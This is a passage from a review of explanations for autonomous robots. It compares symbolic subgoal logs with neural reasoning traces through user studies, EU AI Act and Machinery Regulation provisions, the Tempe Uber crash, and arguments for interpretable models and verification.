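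A predicate classifier can catch some errors after the robot has moved. If the gripper comes back with a scalpel instead of a syringe, holding(syringe) should be false, and the robot can stop and plan again. A robot with a free-text trace would need a vision-language model to judge whether the result matches the trace. But a satisfied predicate doesn't prove that the subgoal caused the movement, any more than a consistent trace does. For example, a robot that always opens the bin first will satisfy the subgoal open(bin) even if the subgoal has no effect on what it does.

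A check before the movement can prevent some of these errors. Jin and colleagues added one in which a vision-language model turns the instruction into a short structured record of the target object, whether it exists, which actions are allowed and whether to proceed. On blank, impossible or negated instructions, such as "do not pick up the black bowl", OpenVLA had produced almost the same movement as before in 92.7% of cases. The check reduced this to 2.8% and still let 94.0% of normal commands through. With less predictable wording, it caught 78.0% of the invalid instructions. The record gives a faithful reason when the check stops the robot, but it doesn't explain how the arm moves when the robot is allowed to continue.

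Symbolic subgoals make the overwriting test easier. The syringe domain has five actions, so an engineer can put the robot in front of a closed bin, ask for *open* and then *pick*, and record the results with the classifiers. Asking for *open* when the lid is already up would show whether the arm responds to the bin or only repeats a learned motion. A free-text trace has no complete list of alternatives to try, and someone has to judge whether each movement fits each sentence. But an engineer who only reads the plan has no more evidence about the arm than someone who reads a neural robot's trace.

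## Studies of people who receive the explanations

Researchers need experiments with people to find out whether an explanation helps the person who hears it. Some experiments test understanding by asking people why a robot failed or what it will do next. Others record decisions, such as whether people reject bad advice. Many only ask people how much they trust the robot or how well they think they understand it.

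These measures don't have to change together. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* describes over-trust as a mismatch between a person's trust in a robot and how trustworthy the robot is. If a robot keeps choosing the wrong bin, an explanation that increases the nurse's trust in the robot does harm.

Ratings of understanding and trust have a similar weakness, because people can rate both highly and still be wrong about what the robot would do in a new situation. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) tested explanations computed from logical rules about objects, such as a rule against leaving a shop with goods the robot hasn't bought. People rated their agreement with "I understand how the robot makes decisions" and with a statement about trusting the robot to obey norms. Trust was significantly higher with the full explanations than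 with more superficial ones.

### Subgoals in a cooking game

*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022) measured participants' decisions. Participants played a chef who had to deliver several meals on time, moving between stations for gathering, cutting, cooking, plating and delivery. An on-screen adviser called Manager Molly used a PDDL domain and a symbolic planner to suggest each next action.

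The researchers recruited 120 people online and excluded 15 who made no effort to play, leaving seven groups of 15. One group played without advice. Each of the other six received one of three kinds of message from an adviser that was either always correct or wrong about 15% of the time.

| Message | Example |
|---|---|
| Action alone | "Chop the tomato." |
| Causal links | "Chop the tomato for the salad meal or pasta meal or veggie burger meal." |
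| Subgoal | "Chop the tomato for the salad meal." |

Each subgoal was a meal to deliver, in effect a predicate such as delivered(salad), which a template turned into English. To produce bad advice, the researchers replaced the right action with one required for a later meal. The advice still looked sensible because the chef would eventually have to take that action. The researchers warned players that Molly might make mistakes.

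After a tutorial and a practice game, everyone played two games of three meals each with their group's kind of advice, then a final game without any. The score was the total overtime,

cost = Σ (time delivered − time due)

summed over the meals.

All three groups with the unreliable adviser followed most of its good advice. The group that saw subgoals avoided more of the bad advice than the group that saw only the action and the group that saw causal links. Das and colleagues report that both differences were significant in the game with an Asian menu, but neither was in the game with an Italian menu.

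Subgoals also helped people play better. The subgoal group with a reliable adviser had the least overtime of all seven groups in both games, and significantly less than the players without advice. In the final game, after the advice had stopped, the two groups that had seen subgoals did best, but their lead was significant only over the group that had received unreliable advice with no explanation. The paper concludes that people learned the task better from subgoals than from causal links, but it reports no significant difference between those groups in the final game.

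Another 20 people watched 25 short clips and chose the message that best helped them understand the chef's next action. They preferred subgoals to causal links, and causal links to the action alone.

Causal links did poorly even though they are the explanations a program can prove correct from the plan. The sentence about three meals is accurate, but a player who reads it still doesn't know which meal Molly is working on. So when a plan has many correct explanations, naming the subgoal may be better than listing everything an action makes possible.

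The experiment probably favoured subgoals, though, because Molly's bad advice was always for the wrong meal, and the subgoal message named the meal. If the salad was due first and Molly suggested boiling broth "for preparing the soup", the message revealed the mistake. The syringe robot's choice of general-waste is the same kind of mistake. Misreading an open lid as closed is different, because "open the bin to dispose of the syringe" sounds just as sensible when the bin is already open. The experiment doesn't show that subgoals help people catch errors of perception or movement.

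The study has other limits. With 15 people in each group, a few unusually careful players could change a result. The adviser was text on a screen, not a robot holding a needle, and the researchers fixed the subgoals by hand. All the players were novices, they played for about 40 minutes, and the unreliable adviser was tested at only one error rate.

### Subgoals without predicates

People may also find subgoals helpful when they come from a neural policy. Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, extracted subgoals from an agent that had learned to cross a small grid by picking up a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. A second network, a world model, had learned to predict what each action would do, but it had no predicates or action models.

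Their program looks for points on the route that are hard to avoid. It takes a state on the best route, makes a few random moves in the learned world model, and lets the agent's policy continue from there. The importance of the state s is

I(s) = trials that return to s / all trials

The program marks a subgoal where importance drops from above average to below average. It found three subgoals in the grid: getting the key, passing through the door and reaching the goal.

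Sixty people then saw pictures of the agent's route that showed only the nine squares in front of the agent. The pictures covered every step, only the subgoals, or steps chosen at random. People rated the subgoals better than the random steps on whether the route was predictable, on brevity and overall. They also rated the subgoals as briefer than the full route. But Sakai and colleagues recommend showing every step to people who want to follow the whole process.

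Among people who rated an explanation's predictive value at 4 or 5 out of 5, the average overall rating was 4.07 for succinct explanations and 3.23 for wordier ones. Among the rest, brevity made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, people saw explanations of why the agent was about to take its next action. One version listed all the subgoals that a mistaken plan would have missed, and the other listed only the first. People rated the shorter version as more succinct, but the other ratings didn't differ significantly. Opinions of the shorter version varied more, perhaps because some people wanted to know what would happen after the agent had the key.

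Asking people whether they could predict the route measures only their confidence, unless they then have to draw it. The experiment suggests that people like a short list of subgoals, but it doesn't show that the list improves their predictions. The agent also didn't use these subgoals to make decisions. They mark the bottlenecks that the learned model predicts in the task, so they could help a person without being a faithful account of the policy.

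### Explaining failures to people who aren't engineers

Diagnosing a fault is a better test, because it has a right answer and a person on the ward may have to do it. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed people a simulated Fetch robot that was supposed to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being out of reach or hidden from view. People first diagnosed six failures and suggested a fix for each without help, then did the same for twelve more, with or without an explanation.

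The explanations combined three kinds of information. "Robot could not find the object" gives only the failed action. Adding "because the object is hidden from view" gives the context. A longer version adds history by mentioning that the robot had finished scanning the objects in front of it.

The researchers excluded ten people who made no mistakes even without help, which left 70 in five groups of 13 to 15. Explanations with context improved diagnosis significantly more than no explanation or an explanation that named only the failed action. They also led to better fixes than no explanation. Explanations with both context and history worked best overall, and were especially useful for faults inside the robot, which the pictures didn't show.

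A symbolic log could supply all three pieces if it has a predicate such as hidden(milk) and a classifier that evaluates that predicate correctly. In the experiment, the researchers had staged the failures, so the context was sure to be true.

They then trained a small neural network on kitchen scenes to write the best kind of explanation. Across ten training runs, it produced exactly the right sentence for about 82% of failures in an unfamiliar office. In a second study with 41 people, the best of the ten networks helped about as much as the scripted sentences. With only 12 to 15 people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The network had learned to reproduce scripted sentences, so the result is weak evidence about how well the freer text of a modern language model would work.

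In *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024), LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues showed 186 people videos of a real Fetch robot trying to take a screw from a bin and put it in a tray. An experimenter made the robot fail by emptying the bin, moving it, or putting the tray out of reach. Each person watched three videos, with a different failure and a different kind of message in each, and chose the cause from a list.

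One message was "I could not complete my task." Another named the failed subgoal and action, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." The third named a violated assumption, such as an expected position or distance, and the subgoal that the violation ruled out. To produce this third message, the researchers added programs to the robot's behaviour tree to check conditions before and after each action, much as predicate classifiers check preconditions and effects.

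| | No explanation | Failed subgoal and action | Violated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cause: bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct cause: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Correct cause: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Confidence in diagnosis (1 to 7) | 5.21 | 5.72 | 6.00 |

Explanations that named the failed subgoal and action significantly raised trust and confidence, but they didn't help people diagnose the failure when the experimenter had moved the bin. When the bin was empty, the explanation helped some people and misled others. About 52% of those who heard it wrongly concluded that the robot couldn't detect screws that were in the bin, compared with 5% of those who got no explanation. A robot can't detect screws in an empty bin, so the explanation was true, but it suggested that there were screws to detect.

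The study by LeMasurier and colleagues shows that a log of only symbolic subgoals and failed actions can raise trust while leading people to look for the wrong fault. People did much better when the robot also checked and reported the condition that had gone wrong. Part of the difference may come from timing, because the robot reported violated assumptions before trying the action but reported other failures only afterwards. The study also didn't test false reports. If the robot had said a full bin was empty, people might have believed it just as confidently.

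All these messages came from templates, which produced some ungrammatical sentences. LeMasurier and colleagues planned to compare them with text from a language model, and *Templated vs. Generative*, by LeMasurier and another group of co-authors, makes that comparison. According to Love and colleagues, people in the follow-up study found the generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than the templated ones. Love and colleagues describe the result in one sentence, without giving the size of the difference or specifying whether "understandable" refers to a rating or a test of diagnosis. Still, users won't necessarily prefer fluent text to an awkward template.

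### A reliable planner earns more trust

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared trust in Fast Downward, a symbolic planner, with trust in GPT-4o. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Each person saw two plans from each of four planners: Fast Downward, GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o with explanations, and a version of GPT-4o that revised its plan from a line the person picked. Fast Downward's plans were always right. Half the plans from the other three were wrong.

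| Planner | Plans judged correctly, out of 2 | Trust after feedback (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o with explanations | 1.76 | not significantly different from GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o with revision | 1.38 | 4.45 |

People trusted Fast Downward far more, even before they learned whether its plans had worked, so they could see some of the difference in quality for themselves. The study labelled the planners only A to D, and Fast Downward gave no reasons for its plans, so the result doesn't show that people trusted it for being symbolic. The gap in trust might disappear with a current language model that plans as well as a symbolic planner.

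Explanations significantly improved people's judgments of GPT-4o's plans, but the comparison isn't fair. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one began by saying whether the plan was right, for example "This plan is wrong because the robot misses the steps...". People judged the plan after reading this when they had explanations, but before any feedback when they had GPT-4o alone. Even with explanations, about one in eight of their judgments were wrong.

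Letting people choose where to revise the plan seemed to raise trust and lower accuracy. Neither change was significant, but Chen and colleagues are right to worry about the combination, because a person who has helped revise a plan may check it less carefully, even though the same model wrote the new version.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that fits the same pattern. People worked with two language-model planners and with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Everyone completed the task with the language-model planners, taking an average of 5.2 steps with one and 6.4 with the other. The learned policy took an average of 10.2 steps, and four people gave up on it in frustration. Average trust was 84.9 and 81.1 for the planners and 57.1 for the policy. Since the least trusted robot was also the slowest,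 these scores are weak evidence of how well any of the three could explain its actions.

### Feeling informed and judging well

Several recent studies of generated explanations rely on ratings. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three versions of an assistive robot's explanations for avoiding obstacles. People tended to rate the version with richer detail highest. After correction for multiple comparisons, its advantage over one of the other versions remained statistically significant for how complete the explanation seemed, but not for how dependable the robot seemed.

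*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) had language models explain the charts that engineers use to show what influenced an AI system. On five-point scales, these explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 and their trust by 0.26. The analysis suggests that trust rose because people felt they understood. If so, a false sense of understanding could also raise trust.

To tell these apart, researchers can deliberately include errors. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave secondary-school graduates hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they had to rely on the explanation. They earned 25 cents for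 each correct judgment of whether an answer was right.

Each group of 25 saw the answer alone or with one kind of explanation. Good judgment means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a simple measure of it is

D = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong)

A person who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. The last column below follows from the study's acceptance rates.

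| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | D, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Judged by acceptance of right and wrong answers together, every kind of explanation improved judgment, and the full trace improved it as much as the two-sided argument did.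 Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments and has a standard error of roughly five points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

People rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it couldn't show how the first model had reached its answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

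How much a nurse likes an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps, and the same applies to symbolic explanations. People preferred subgoals in the cooking game, but the better evidence for them is that players rejected more bad advice.

Two-sided explanations might suit robots. After saying "I'm putting the syringe in general-waste", the syringe robot could add that this bin isn't the rigid container for needles. A program could generate that objection from a predicate for the type of bin, if an engineer had included one.

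### A comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to compare predicate subgoals with a neural policy's own account of its behaviour on the same robot and task. The pilot with the learned policy compared the systems' performance. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) also comes close. It compared explanations drawn from a real robot's own modules with those from a vision-language model alone, but it measured accuracy, not how people used the explanations.

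A suitable study could use one robot arm in a mock hospital room and control it in two ways. In one, a symbolic planner would set subgoals for the skills that move the arm. In the other, a vision-language-action model would write a reasoning trace before each movement. People trust a robot more when it performs better, so they would prefer the explanations from whichever controller did better. To prevent this, the researchers would have to choose recordings with the same success rate and the same kinds of failure for both.

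The planted failures should include some that the explanation hides:

| Failure | What the symbolic robot would report |
|---|---|
| It chooses the wrong bin | "I'm putting the syringe in general-waste." |
| It reads a closed lid as open | "The bin is open." |
| It misses the syringe and closes its fingers | "I'm holding the syringe." |
| Its arm heads for a scalpel | "I'm picking up the syringe." |

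A person can catch the first failure by reading the explanation alone. To catch the other three, they have to compare the explanation with the scene, which someone who trusts the explanation too much may not do. The cooking game included only errors like the first.

Different groups would watch the recordings with no explanation, with the subgoals in a fixed sentence, or with the neural robot's own trace. Another group would read the trace after an editor had matched it to the subgoals in length and style, so that fluency alone couldn't explain the result. The last group would read an explanation written by a language model that had seen only the video. If that explanation worked as well as the others, the benefit wouldn't depend on access to the robot's decision.

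Each recording would stop before the outcome. People would first decide whether to let the robot continue, then predict its next action, then see what happened and diagnose any failure. They would rate their trust last. The researchers could calculate D from the decisions to continue and compare it with the ratings. To test predictions properly, they would also need changed scenes, such as one where the bin is already open. If a robot always reaches for the lid, a nurse who understands it should predict that it will reach for the lid even when the bin is open.

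Such a study would need larger groups than most of those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct decisions, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need to make about 350 independent judgments. If each person judges 12 recordings, each group needs at least 30 people, and in practice more, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

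The participants should include nurses, who know what a sharps bin is for and have other things to attend to. They should be able to ask questions, since a planner's main advantage may be that it can answer "why not the other way?" They may also need help thinking of questions. In a pilot by Fouilhé and colleagues, people without training often struggled to think of any and used the explanations less than the researchers had intended, so the final system suggested questions. A study of the syringe robot could suggest questions to half its participants and record who asks why the robot chose that bin.

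## What high-stakes robot tasks require of an explanation

The nurse who tells a robot what to do may need an explanation from it, and so may the patient within reach of its arm. If the needle injures someone, an investigator will need to find out how it happened. Before any hospital can buy the robot, someone also has to judge whether it is safe enough to sell.

| Who, and when | What they need | What predicate subgoals supply | What a neural reasoning trace supplies |
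|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, before approving a plan | The goal, the steps in order, the facts the plan relies on | All three | A plan in words, which the arm may not follow |
| Patient or bystander, during the task | What the arm will do next, how close it will come, how to stop it | The next action, but not the arm's path | The next movement in words, if the text arrives in time |
| Investigator, after an accident | Sensor data, the robot's picture of the scene, its commands, the movements of arm and people, software versions, all on one clock | The robot's picture of the scene and its choice of action | The text the network wrote before each movement |
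| Certifier, before sale | Requirements, test results, known limits, what happens when a part fails | A model in which a program can check some requirements | Examples to read |

Predicates suit the operator best because the nurse can read the goal, check the four actions and confirm the three facts behind them before the arm moves. Approving a reasoning trace doesn't amount to approving the movement, since the arm may not follow the text.

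A patient mostly needs a warning. Sakai and Nagai note that a team of people and robots responding to a disaster may have no time for explanations, and a patient who sees a needle coming has even less. A light, a sound and a stop button would help more than a sentence about preconditions. The only question that matters to the patient may be "What are you going to do?" Sakai and Nagai observe that people often need to ask a robot this but seldom need to ask each other, because they have similar bodies and backgrounds.

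The investigator needs more than either kind of record. A predicate log can be wrong, so someone has to compare it with the camera images the classifiers used as input. The certifier has to judge tasks the robot hasn't done yet, and an explanation of one past decision is weak evidence about those.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and allows "high-risk" systems only under detailed rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI (EUR-Lex), which came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed those rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The requirements for logs, transparency and oversight now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the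 standards for high-risk systems had come out by then, and it concerns quality management.

A second law, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. EUR-Lex (2026) has a consolidated text from before the Omnibus. Six provisions in the two laws bear on explanation:

| Provision | What it requires | Does it mention reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs of events | No |
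| AI Act, Article 13 | Output that the organisation using the system can interpret, and clear instructions | Only "where applicable" |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who can understand, override and stop the system | No, but they must be able to interpret its output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for someone affected by certain decisions | Yes |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.6 | Communication of planned actions to operators | Yes |
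| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | A record of safety-related decision-making | Data on the process |

Article 12 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logs that trace events, to help people spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system after sale and in use. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Even there, the required contents are times of use, the reference database, the matching inputs and the people who verified the result. A robot's log could meet the wording of the article without giving any reasons for what the robot did.

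The European Commission's *Article 13* page says the hospital must receive instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, and "where applicable" its ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says the people who oversee the system must be able to notice malfunctions, remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output, and stop it safely. A screen showing in(syringe, general-waste) would help with most of this, as would a good camera view and a stop button.

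Only Article 86 creates a right to an explanation, and few people hurt by a robot could use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right belongs to someone facing a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects and that an organisation based on a listed high-risk system. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A patient might qualify if an AI triage system sent them to the back of an emergency queue, but a patient scratched by a robot arm generally wouldn't, because nobody made a decision about them. The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86 itself, but the list of high-risk systems that the article depends on has no effect until December 2027.

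### Machines that must say why

The Machinery Regulation contains the clearest demand for reasons, under the heading of ergonomics. Where relevant, a machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy must communicate "what it is going to do and why" to operators in a comprehensible manner. Operators include the people who install, maintain, clean or move the machine as well as those who run it, so the definition covers the nurse but not the patient in the bed.

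This clause requires a comprehensible reason, but not necessarily the one that produced the action. The explanation "I'm opening the bin so that I can put the syringe in it" would meet the requirement whether it came from a planner's causal links or from a language model's guess. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the clause by providing a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

The regulation also requires such machines to record data on safety-related decision-making in software that performs a safety function. The manufacturer must make it possible to keep this data for a year, but "exclusively" so that authorities who make a reasoned request can check that the machine conforms. This rule doesn't give an injured nurse access to the data, although a court might order access under another rule. A separate log of interventions and safety software versions must be kept for five years.

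A program that stops the arm when a person comes too close performs a safety function, but a planner that chooses a bin may not. If it doesn't, the manufacturer could comply without storing any subgoals. Someone investigating a needle injury would then have a year of data about emergency stops but no record of why the needle was in general waste.

Machinery used to come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on logs, transparency, oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 86 isn't among the rules they must reflect. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows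 occupational risks, describes the aim as reorganising the duties rather than dropping them, and adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The syringe robot would probably count as machinery. A robot that gave injections would be a medical device, and medical devices stay directly under the AI Act. But by August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people equally well, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited.

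### What commentators add

Descriptions of these laws often overstate or understate what the texts require. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for compliance when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confused delegation and poor oversight. That is sensible advice to an engineer, since a log of predicates would not show that the nurse thought a colleague had checked the goal. But Article 12 doesn't mention delegation, and its general terms leave much room for argument about what a log must contain.

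Trade unionists have the opposite complaint. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. Because there is no record, nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They write that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific duties equivalent to those of the AI Act. They are right about data governance and bias, but they leave out the rule on recording safety decisions. From January 2027, a forklift of that kind might well have to keep a record. That rule still wouldn't entitle the driver or the safety representative to see it, so a narrower version of the complaint holds.

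The word "might" is needed because "self-evolving" could cover any network that learned from data, or only one that keeps learning after sale. Industry groups raised a similar concern in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), warning that people would interpret some of the new requirements differently. In its commentary on Article 86, AlgoSoc agrees with the narrow reading and adds that the article matters only where data protection law doesn't already give a person the right to an explanation.

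### Standards for robots, medical devices and cars

The engineering body IEEE has a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, which is more relevant here than either law. In a 2021 paper on the draft, Alan Winfield and colleagues define transparency as the transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and suited to the person receiving it. This is nearly the same as requiring an explanation to be true, faithful and useful.

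The standard has separate scales from 0 to 5 for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. For users, level 1 is a manual. At level 3, a user can ask the robot what it has just done and immediately get a brief explanation. At level 4, the user can ask what the robot would do in another situation, and at level 5, the robot explains itself continuously and adapts to the user. The standard doesn't set the level a robot has to reach.

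A planner with an accurate action model is well suited to levels 3 and 4 because it can look up a causal link or plan again from an imagined state. A reasoning trace can provide the wording of a level 3 explanation, but researchers have to test whether it also meets the condition about causes. The driving models acted against their own justifications in more than a quarter of scenes, which suggests that a trace often wouldn't meet it.

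To help investigators, Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, to store its sensor readings and internal states. Predicates would take up little space in such a box. The syringe robot's whole symbolic history fits on a few lines, whereas a minute of video takes up megabytes. It might be tempting to delete the video to save space, but it is the only record that could show whether open(bin) was true.

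Guidance for medical devices puts less emphasis on individual decisions. In June 2024, the US, Canadian and British regulators published joint principles on the transparency of machine-learning devices. They want users and patients to know what a device is for, how it performs, where it fails and, when the information is available, what its logic is. The principles are not binding, and a well-tested device can satisfy them even if its logic is unknown.

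Car regulators mainly require records of events. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The car must record the time whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. It doesn't have to record how the system classified an obstacle, so an investigator could learn from the stored data that the car didn't brake, but not that the system had misclassified a person as a bicycle.

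### The Tempe crash

In one fatal accident that mistake was central, and the investigators could reconstruct it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report in November 2019. Since the car was a development vehicle, it had recorded its own classifications in detail:

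| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | Predicted movement | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet | No |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | "Other" or vehicle, alternating | Standing still, or moving along the next lane | No |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane | No |
| 1.5 | "Other" | Standing still | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the lane | Fully |

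The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did nothing for one second, because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent needless hard braking. It then sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The investigators asked when the car had detected her and what it had classified her as. A log of predicates such as bicycle(object) and in-path(object), with the times they changed, would have shown both. The NTSB noted in its preliminary report, two months after the crash, that the self-driving system had been working normally and had produced no fault messages, so an ordinary fault log would have shown neither.

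They also asked why the predictions were so poor. Here the predicates would have given a strong hint, because the predicted movement changed whenever the classification did. One cause was a design rule that when the system reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. An engineer has to find that rule in the software. Another cause was that Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so the system never predicted that Herzberg would cross the road. A log can't record an idea that is missing from its vocabulary, though an investigator who knows the vocabulary can notice the gap.

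The planner's log could also show why the car didn't brake at 1.2 seconds, if the engineers had given the delay its own predicate. It would not show why they chose a one-second delay, why Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove, or why Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one.

Much of the investigation was about people. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator looking at a phone instead of the road, which it established from phone records and a camera inside the car. It also blamed Uber for weak safety procedures and for failing to guard against operators' growing complacency, findings that required interviews and company documents.

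A reasoning trace might have read "A bicycle is travelling in the next lane, so I am keeping my speed." If it had been faithful, investigators would have learned roughly the same thing from it as from the predicates. It still wouldn't have helped the operator, who wasn't looking, or Herzberg, who couldn't see it.

### Does a dangerous machine have to be interpretable?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models wherever possible, instead of a second model that explains the first. She reasons that if the explanations matched the first model perfectly, the second model could replace it. The explanations must therefore sometimes be wrong. If they are wrong 10% of the time, users can't tell which 10%, and the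 people affected have to worry about both models.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests in records from Florida about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula. Rudin makes the claim about accuracy most firmly for data in meaningful columns, like criminal records. Camera images are harder, though Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples.

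Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin illustrate the usual objection to requiring explanations with a talk at an AI conference in 2018. The audience had to choose between a human surgeon who could explain everything but had a 15% chance of killing the patient, and a robot arm that could explain nothing but had a 2% chance. All but one voted for the robot. Rudin and Radin reply that nobody had asked why the robot must be a black box. If an interpretable robot could also reach 2%, the audience didn't have to choose between an explanation and a lower risk of death.

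That reply works only if such a robot exists. If it doesn't, the case for reliability is strong, and medicine already accepts it. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. He concludes that careful evidence of accuracy should take priority over explanation. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) share Rudin's distrust of explanations added afterwards, but it leads them to London's conclusion, and they recommend testing medical AI thoroughly.

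Testing has a price, which robots make easy to calculate. If a robot handles n syringes without a failure, and the trials are independent, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 syringes, the robot has to handle about 30,000 without a mistake. At 100 a day that takes 300 days, and the result may no longer hold if the network is retrained. Such testing is even less practical for road deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in 2016 that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was as safe as American drivers.

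Test results also apply only to conditions like those tested. A hospital that buys new bins with clear lids is using the robot in untested conditions without knowing it. Someone who can see that the robot relies on a lid detector at least knows what to retest, so an interpretable part is useful even if nobody ever needs an explanation from it.

The dispute is less deadlocked for robots than the surgeon vote makes it seem, because different parts of a robot can use different kinds of model. Planners still do about as well as the best language models at planning, and some robots with action models did far better than the same language model alone. Requiring an interpretable model for choosing the steps, as Rudin would, therefore sacrifices little performance. But there is often no interpretable model that moves the arm or reads the camera as well as a neural network does. A hospital that insisted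 on one for those tasks might have more needle injuries, even if it could explain them better.

### Checking without explaining

Verification means proving that everything a model allows meets some requirement. It uses the same symbols as explanation but doesn't require anyone to ask a question or understand an answer.

Suppose the hospital decides that the robot must never hold a needle while the bin is shut, since it would then have nowhere to put it. In temporal logic, a notation for requirements on the whole course of a task, the rule is

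□ ¬(holding(syringe) ∧ closed(bin))

where □ means "always", ¬ "not" and ∧ "and". Quartey explains why an ordinary goal can't express such a rule: reaching a sofa while avoiding part of the room is a different requirement from ending up at the sofa. LIMP, one of the systems in Quartey's dissertation, translates a person's instruction into explicit constraints on the task, which the person can inspect.

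The robot can reach six states in the syringe domain, so a program can check them all. One state breaks the rule, and the robot gets there by picking up the syringe first. The engineer can fix this by adding open(bin) to the preconditions of *pick*. The five states that remain reachable all obey the rule, and the four-action plan still works.

The proof covers every plan the robot could make with these actions. It still holds when a language model chooses the actions, as long as a program blocks any action whose preconditions fail. The certifier can use the proof without knowing why the robot chooses one plan over another. The nurse could learn from an explanation why the robot opened the bin this morning, but not what it might do tonight.

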